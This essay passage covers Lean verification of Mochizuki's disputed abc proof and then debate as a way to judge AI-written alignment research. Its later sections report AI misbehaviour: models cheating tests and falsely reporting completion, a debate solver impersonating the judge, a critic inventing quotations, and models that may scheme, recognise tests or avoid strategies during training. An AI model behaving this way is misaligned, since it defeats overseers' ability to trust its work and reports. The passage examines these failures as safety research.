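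By April 2026 he saw it mainly as a way to communicate. He thinks the logic of the disputed part is simple, so checking it matters less to him than recording it in a form nobody can misread. He describes a circle that conversations about the theory tend to follow:

1. Its supporters say that the logic is simple.
2. Outsiders feel insulted, or can't believe that anything so simple could give abc.
3. Supporters tell them to study the papers in detail.
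4. Outsiders won't spend years on that without some assurance that the theory is right, such as a clear summary of the argument, which brings the supporters back to saying that the logic is simple.

A proof checked in Lean could break the circle because an outsider could trust it before understanding it. Mochizuki reported that his group had written skeletal Lean code for the last part of the step to Corollary 3.12, though it was not ready for release. The code starts from an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", that is not in the original papers. At the time, the group was early in the first of five planned stages.

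Another team was already trying to verify the theory. Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan, began preparing in 2023 and was announced on 31 March 2026. Its core members include Kedlaya, Hoshi, and the two leaders of the check of Scholze's theorem, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin had earlier said that he would use Lean on IUT only if Japanese experts took part. Hoshi's job was to explain the theory to the others. After more than a year, he said that many of them still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he blamed his own explanations. Topaz said that they could now state the obstacle precisely enough to write it in Lean, but couldn't get past it.

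In July the team published an interim report, ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), which summarises two points that many members found unclear. Mochizuki calculates the size of one object in two ways and treats the results as obviously equivalent, but he doesn't clearly explain why in his papers. He also doesn't explain how one of several possible outputs of his construction is identified with the data determined by the input. In the cube example, this is roughly the question of why the size measured in the container is still h.

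LANA has suspended judgement on whether the difficulty is a gap in the proof or in its own understanding. Still, many of its readers got stuck at the same step, even though they had an expert at hand and did not rely on the simplifications that Mochizuki blames for the trouble in 2018. Their difficulty makes it harder to attribute the objection to careless reading. It does not entirely vindicate Scholze and Stix, since Kedlaya concluded before joining LANA that the inconsistency they seemed to have found came from a miscommunication.

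Someone may have proved abc by a different route. 网易's *刚刚，Claude爆破数论领域，宣称解决abc猜想等数十个数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news article of 8 December 2026, reports that the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a strong form of abc, which he and an anonymous collaborator had found with heavy use of Claude. So far he had released 41 files containing the statements of the theorems but not the proofs. A checked proof would settle whether abc is true, but not whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

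### Is Lean a neutral judge?

James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and then wrote critically about the theory, doubts that Lean can end the dispute. He says that whether to merge the copies or keep them apart is "a coding choice", so each side could write its own version and reject the other's. Mochizuki calls this absurd, and if the goal is to prove abc itself, he has the stronger argument. The conjecture can be stated using only whole numbers, primes and powers. If Mochizuki's group kept the copies apart and reached a correct statement of abc with no gaps, Scholze could read that statement and accept the result, whatever he thought of the labels.

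Boyd's worry is much stronger when the goal is to formalise only the disputed step. To check that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, someone has to write Theorem 3.11 in Lean as a premise. If they write it so that it already includes the claim that the container measures both objects on one scale with no hidden conversion, the corollary might follow in a few lines, but a critic would say that the premise assumed what was in dispute. Mochizuki partly concedes this. He expects that formalising the step, properly understood, will show that people should really be interested in the proof of Theorem 3.11. He also admits that what code verifies can differ from what people take it to mean.

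A failure to formalise Mochizuki's theory would be harder to interpret than a success. Mochizuki could say that the people who tried hadn't understood the theory, and his critics could say that there was nothing to formalise. An unfinished Lean file wouldn't show who was right, because it would look the same in either case. AI might make this even harder, because an agent that met a gap at Corollary 3.12 could fill it with its own argument, as a human editor might. Mathematicians would then have a proof of abc but could disagree about whose proof it was.

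### Moving a debate into Lean

Suppose Alice says she has proved abc and Bob says she hasn't. The judge has them agree on a statement of the conjecture in Lean, which takes only a few lines. Alice outlines her proof, marking each unproved step, and Bob picks the step he trusts least. Alice must then prove that step or break it into smaller ones. The debate narrows as it would if people were deciding the final question, but here Lean checks the final step, so the verdict doesn't depend on which school trained the judge. Bob doesn't need to explain what is wrong with Corollary 3.12, and Alice gains nothing by saying he hasn't studied enough.

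The judge still has to read the opening statement, which in other fields of mathematics may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. There must also be a deadline. If Alice misses it, the fair verdict is that she has not shown her claim, which is weaker than saying that it is false. This follows O'Neil's rule about the burden of proof, and it would sometimes be hard on a person with a correct but unusual theory. This rule seems reasonable for a system that can produce Lean code quickly, but less reasonable for a mathematician working alone.

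Translating the arguments into Lean would settle few of the disputes that divide experts. Lean could check that Wilf and Miller had multiplied their probabilities correctly, but not whether a leaked virus had a one in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market. It could verify that a camera sensor has a phi of zero, but Dehaene and Tononi would still disagree just as much about whether phi has anything to do with consciousness. In each case the two sides disagree about a premise, and Lean takes premises as given.

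Mathematicians disagree about some axioms. Constructivists want a proof that an object exists to give a method for finding it, so they reject some proofs that most other mathematicians accept, such as those that only derive a contradiction from assuming the object doesn't exist. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so a constructivist can see at once whether to object, but it can't determine which axioms either side should accept.

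## AI-written safety research: judging work in a field without agreed standards

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, has no equivalent of Lean. Researchers can check each other's code and arithmetic, but they disagree about which kinds of evidence show that a system is safe. AI systems are starting to do this research. Debate is one proposed way for people to decide which of the results to trust.

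*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a typical plan. Developers start with AI agents they have good reason to trust, and use them to study the next, slightly more capable generation. The agents and human researchers combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the new system joins the research and helps to assess its successor. People do less of the work with each generation, and eventually act more like a funding body that reads reports and allocates resources.

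### A claim about honesty

Suppose an AI agent submits a paper claiming that a new training method makes models honest. Alice defends the paper and Bob disputes it before a judge who must decide whether the company should use the method.

| Kind of evidence | What Alice could offer | How Bob could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A proof that a model trained this way earns the most reward by telling the truth | The proof assumes that training finds the best strategy and that whoever gives the rewards can recognise the truth. |
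| Behavioural tests | Thousands of test conversations in which the model admits its mistakes | The model may recognise tests and behave differently elsewhere. |
| The model's internals | A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, finds no sign that it disbelieves what it says | The probe may have learned to detect something that only happened to accompany true statements in the examples used to build it. |

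All of Bob's replies are reasonable, and none shows that the claim is false. Two researchers could accept every result and still disagree about whether the method works, because one trusts tests and the other trusts proofs. For the portraits, experimenters could settle such a dispute with a film of the artist at work. Here, developers would have to put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and see whether it lied. They can't do that safely, so they have to study substitutes, whose quality is hard to check. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests will understand honesty only as well as those tests measure it.

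The word "honest" is also ambiguous. In its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers. Many people would also call someone honest who sincerely repeats a mistake. A proof about rewards for correct answers supports a claim of honesty in the first sense, while a probe that looks for hidden beliefs supports a claim in the second. Alice could prove that a system is honest in one sense and conclude that it is honest in the other. UK AISI warns in the sketch that a debater might define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and that a judge who sees only the last narrow question might not notice. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but the sketch's protocol, prover-estimator debate, doesn't include cross-examination.

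### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

People who study AI risk seem to differ in their standards of evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were experts concerned about AI risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

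The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
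| AI causes extinction or other very severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Even the small change among the concerned group was only partly due to the discussions. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

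Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

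Part of the reason may be arithmetical. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 25% and Bob at 1%, and both see a 30% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If testers find them, Alice will go up to 39% and Bob to 3%. Otherwise, Alice will drop to 19% and Bob to about 0.1%. The gap will be either 36 points or about 19, and the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is the 24 points they started with. This happens whenever two people give the same probability to each result, unless one result would make the lower estimate the higher one. On average, a crux narrows a gap like theirs only if they give its possible results different probabilities. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about what AI would do in the near future and still disagreed about extinction.

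Rosenberg and colleagues explain the disagreement more by differences in worldview than by misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The report leaves open how far people's beliefs about AI risk come from explicit argument, and how far from worldviews they find hard to put into words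 or from motives unrelated to the truth.

With only 22 people, all chosen because they disagreed, the project can't show how common these differences are. Some of the gap may also come from differing definitions. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's summary of the project, Ryan Greenblatt gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Limited changes of mind are also normal in such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

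The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked near-term forecasts from the earlier tournament, which had 169 participants in 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances that then happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. This counts somewhat against the assumption that the world changes slowly, although counting only advances that happened favours anyone who expects many of them. It is also only weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe by 2100.

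If the judge of the honesty paper came from the sceptical group, Alice would do better to present her test conversations than her proof. A judge from the concerned group might give the proof more credit, and a well-trained debater would learn which kind of judge it had.

### Errors that survive review

Human researchers would have these disagreements even without AI. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by AI agents will be harder to judge, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They worry most about tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study it, and someone then has to decide how far the results apply to the next real system.

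Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain a hundred mistakes that reviewers would catch and twenty that they wouldn't. Training penalises the hundred until they disappear. The research has improved, but reviewers now find nothing wrong and may conclude that no mistakes remain. If they trust behavioural tests and pay little attention to theory, the remaining mistakes will mostly be theoretical.

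Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Reviewers could easily correct this once they noticed it, but an argument would be much harder to correct if it relied on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI had picked up from more data than anyone could read. Agents already make plenty of ordinary errors. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

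Science often recovers from bad judgement because later results expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. But AI developers could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find no scheming but share an assumption about how AI agents work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system is equally likely to be scheming or not. An honest system passes every paper's test, and a scheming one has an even chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability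 of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system passes every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Debate has the same problem here as with the ten specialists who had the same teacher. Bob would have to attack the assumption that the papers share, and the judge would have to estimate how likely it is to be false. If the assumption is part of the judge's own paradigm, the judge will probably underestimate that likelihood or fail to recognize it as an assumption at all.

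### The safety case for debate

UK AISI's sketch imagines an AI company that keeps a research agent in an offline data centre. Staff send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and it returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It has trained the agent through debate and continues to do so while the agent works. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker holds several debates about it, and the paper has to pass every time. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

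1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. They continue to do so during use, because the training continues.
4. The few errors that remain are not enough to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim has a large gap, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

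A clash of paradigms would mainly affect the second claim, which requires the human judges, or the models that imitate them, to correctly answer the narrow questions that debates end in. Random mistakes should average out, but a judge who wrongly trusts a certain kind of probe will approve the honesty paper however many times the checker debates it. The sketch suggests testing judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known, and looking for familiar biases elsewhere. According to the sketch, there may also be unfamiliar biases, and it is unclear how low the error rate has to be. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

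To make this easier, the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and covers only research questions, on the expectation that people will be less biased about those. But whether a probe can detect dishonesty is a research question, and it is the kind of question Alice and Bob disagree about. The sketch also acknowledges that good researchers may rely on taste, which they acquired from many examples and can't easily explain step by step. In that case, a debater would have trouble defending a sound judgement.

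The safety case relies mainly on theory, so someone with the sceptics' standards would give it little weight until they saw it work, even if they accepted the proofs. UK AISI doesn't expect theory to be enough, and suggests adding separate arguments from the system's behaviour and from its internals. It also says that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Combining the three kinds of evidence is sensible if they are likely to fail for different reasons, but the judge still has to decide how much weight to give each.

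### What code and mathematics can show

There is now good evidence that debate can help a weak judge when the answers are checkable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and criticised it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. For three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, which is valuable in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

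Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. Their critics were no better than their judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges became less careful when there was a critic. Among the cases where one pair's judge reached the right verdict, it had checked the answer itself in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. A judge of alignment research would be even more likely to do this, because it can't test the honesty paper's main claim by running it, as it could with a program.

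In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between ordinary training with an AI judge and training on the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in its own solution. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time it was 60% complete. Late in debate training, the solver did not use these tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

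The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for objecting, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the judge was much weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solver. It also made pedantic complaints about the wording of problems, but these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, because a mathematics problem usually has one sensible reading. In a debate about honesty, however, a complaint about wording might be the most important point. The judge would find it hard to tell Bob's serious objection to the word "honest" from a critic's quibble.

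In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved slowly, although a version trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. So a model may learn the right answer and still struggle to persuade a judge of it, even in mathematics.

These results support using debate for the checkable parts of alignment research. A critic could find that an agent's code didn't run the experiment its paper describes, or that the statistics are wrong, and the judge could confirm it. That would be very useful, since much of the research will consist of checkable work. The results give much weaker support for using debate to decide what an experiment shows about a future system. Neither study tested that kind of question, and both leave open whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable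 answers.

Researchers could test debate on alignment questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that experts can answer reliably, or giving models research projects that were completed after their training data ends. A debate could be about, for example, whether an old method for detecting deception would work on later models, and researchers could check the verdict against the later results. This would test judgement about alignment instead of mathematics, but it would leave out questions that experts disagree on and no later result has settled.

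### Debate and the ways science makes progress

Science has managed to find truths that nobody knew beforehand, so it is natural to look there for methods of supervising AI. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, compares four ways in which people do this with ways of training models:

| How people make progress | How developers could train models |
|---|---|
| They test ideas against experiments and practical problems. | Reward results that people can verify. |
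| They review each other's work. | Reward whatever a judge approves of, including through debate. |
| They work in good faith on a problem for years and share what they find. | Let a model think for a long time, then train it on what it worked out. |
| They bet on their beliefs in markets. | Train models to forecast, then reward ideas that would change the forecasts. |

Hubinger is sceptical of the second method. He accepts that review works in mathematics, where people can check a proof, although even there researchers can exaggerate a result's importance. He blames p-hacking in other fields on the pressure to please reviewers. Researchers who p-hack try different analyses until one looks statistically significant. He thinks most good science comes from people who care about the problem more than about getting a paper accepted. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose p-hacking, which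 ordinary peer review often lacks. But the opponent also has to please the judge, so debate will help only if the judge thinks p-hacking is wrong.

Hubinger prefers the last two methods. A reader asked how any of these methods would work for philosophy. Experiments and markets don't seem to apply to it, and Hubinger has doubts about review. That leaves long work in good faith, which seems to require an AI that is already aligned and good at philosophy. The same reader worried that people might one day wrongly believe they had such an AI. Another commenter, who had not tested the idea, suggested that experiments might only need to settle a small share of the claims, since this could keep judgements about the rest tied to reality.

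The honesty paper makes both kinds of claim. An experiment can show whether a probe still works on a new model, and forecasters could bet on the result. Whether the probe detects what the model believes depends partly on what counts as a belief in a model, and researchers haven't agreed on an experiment that would settle a bet on that.
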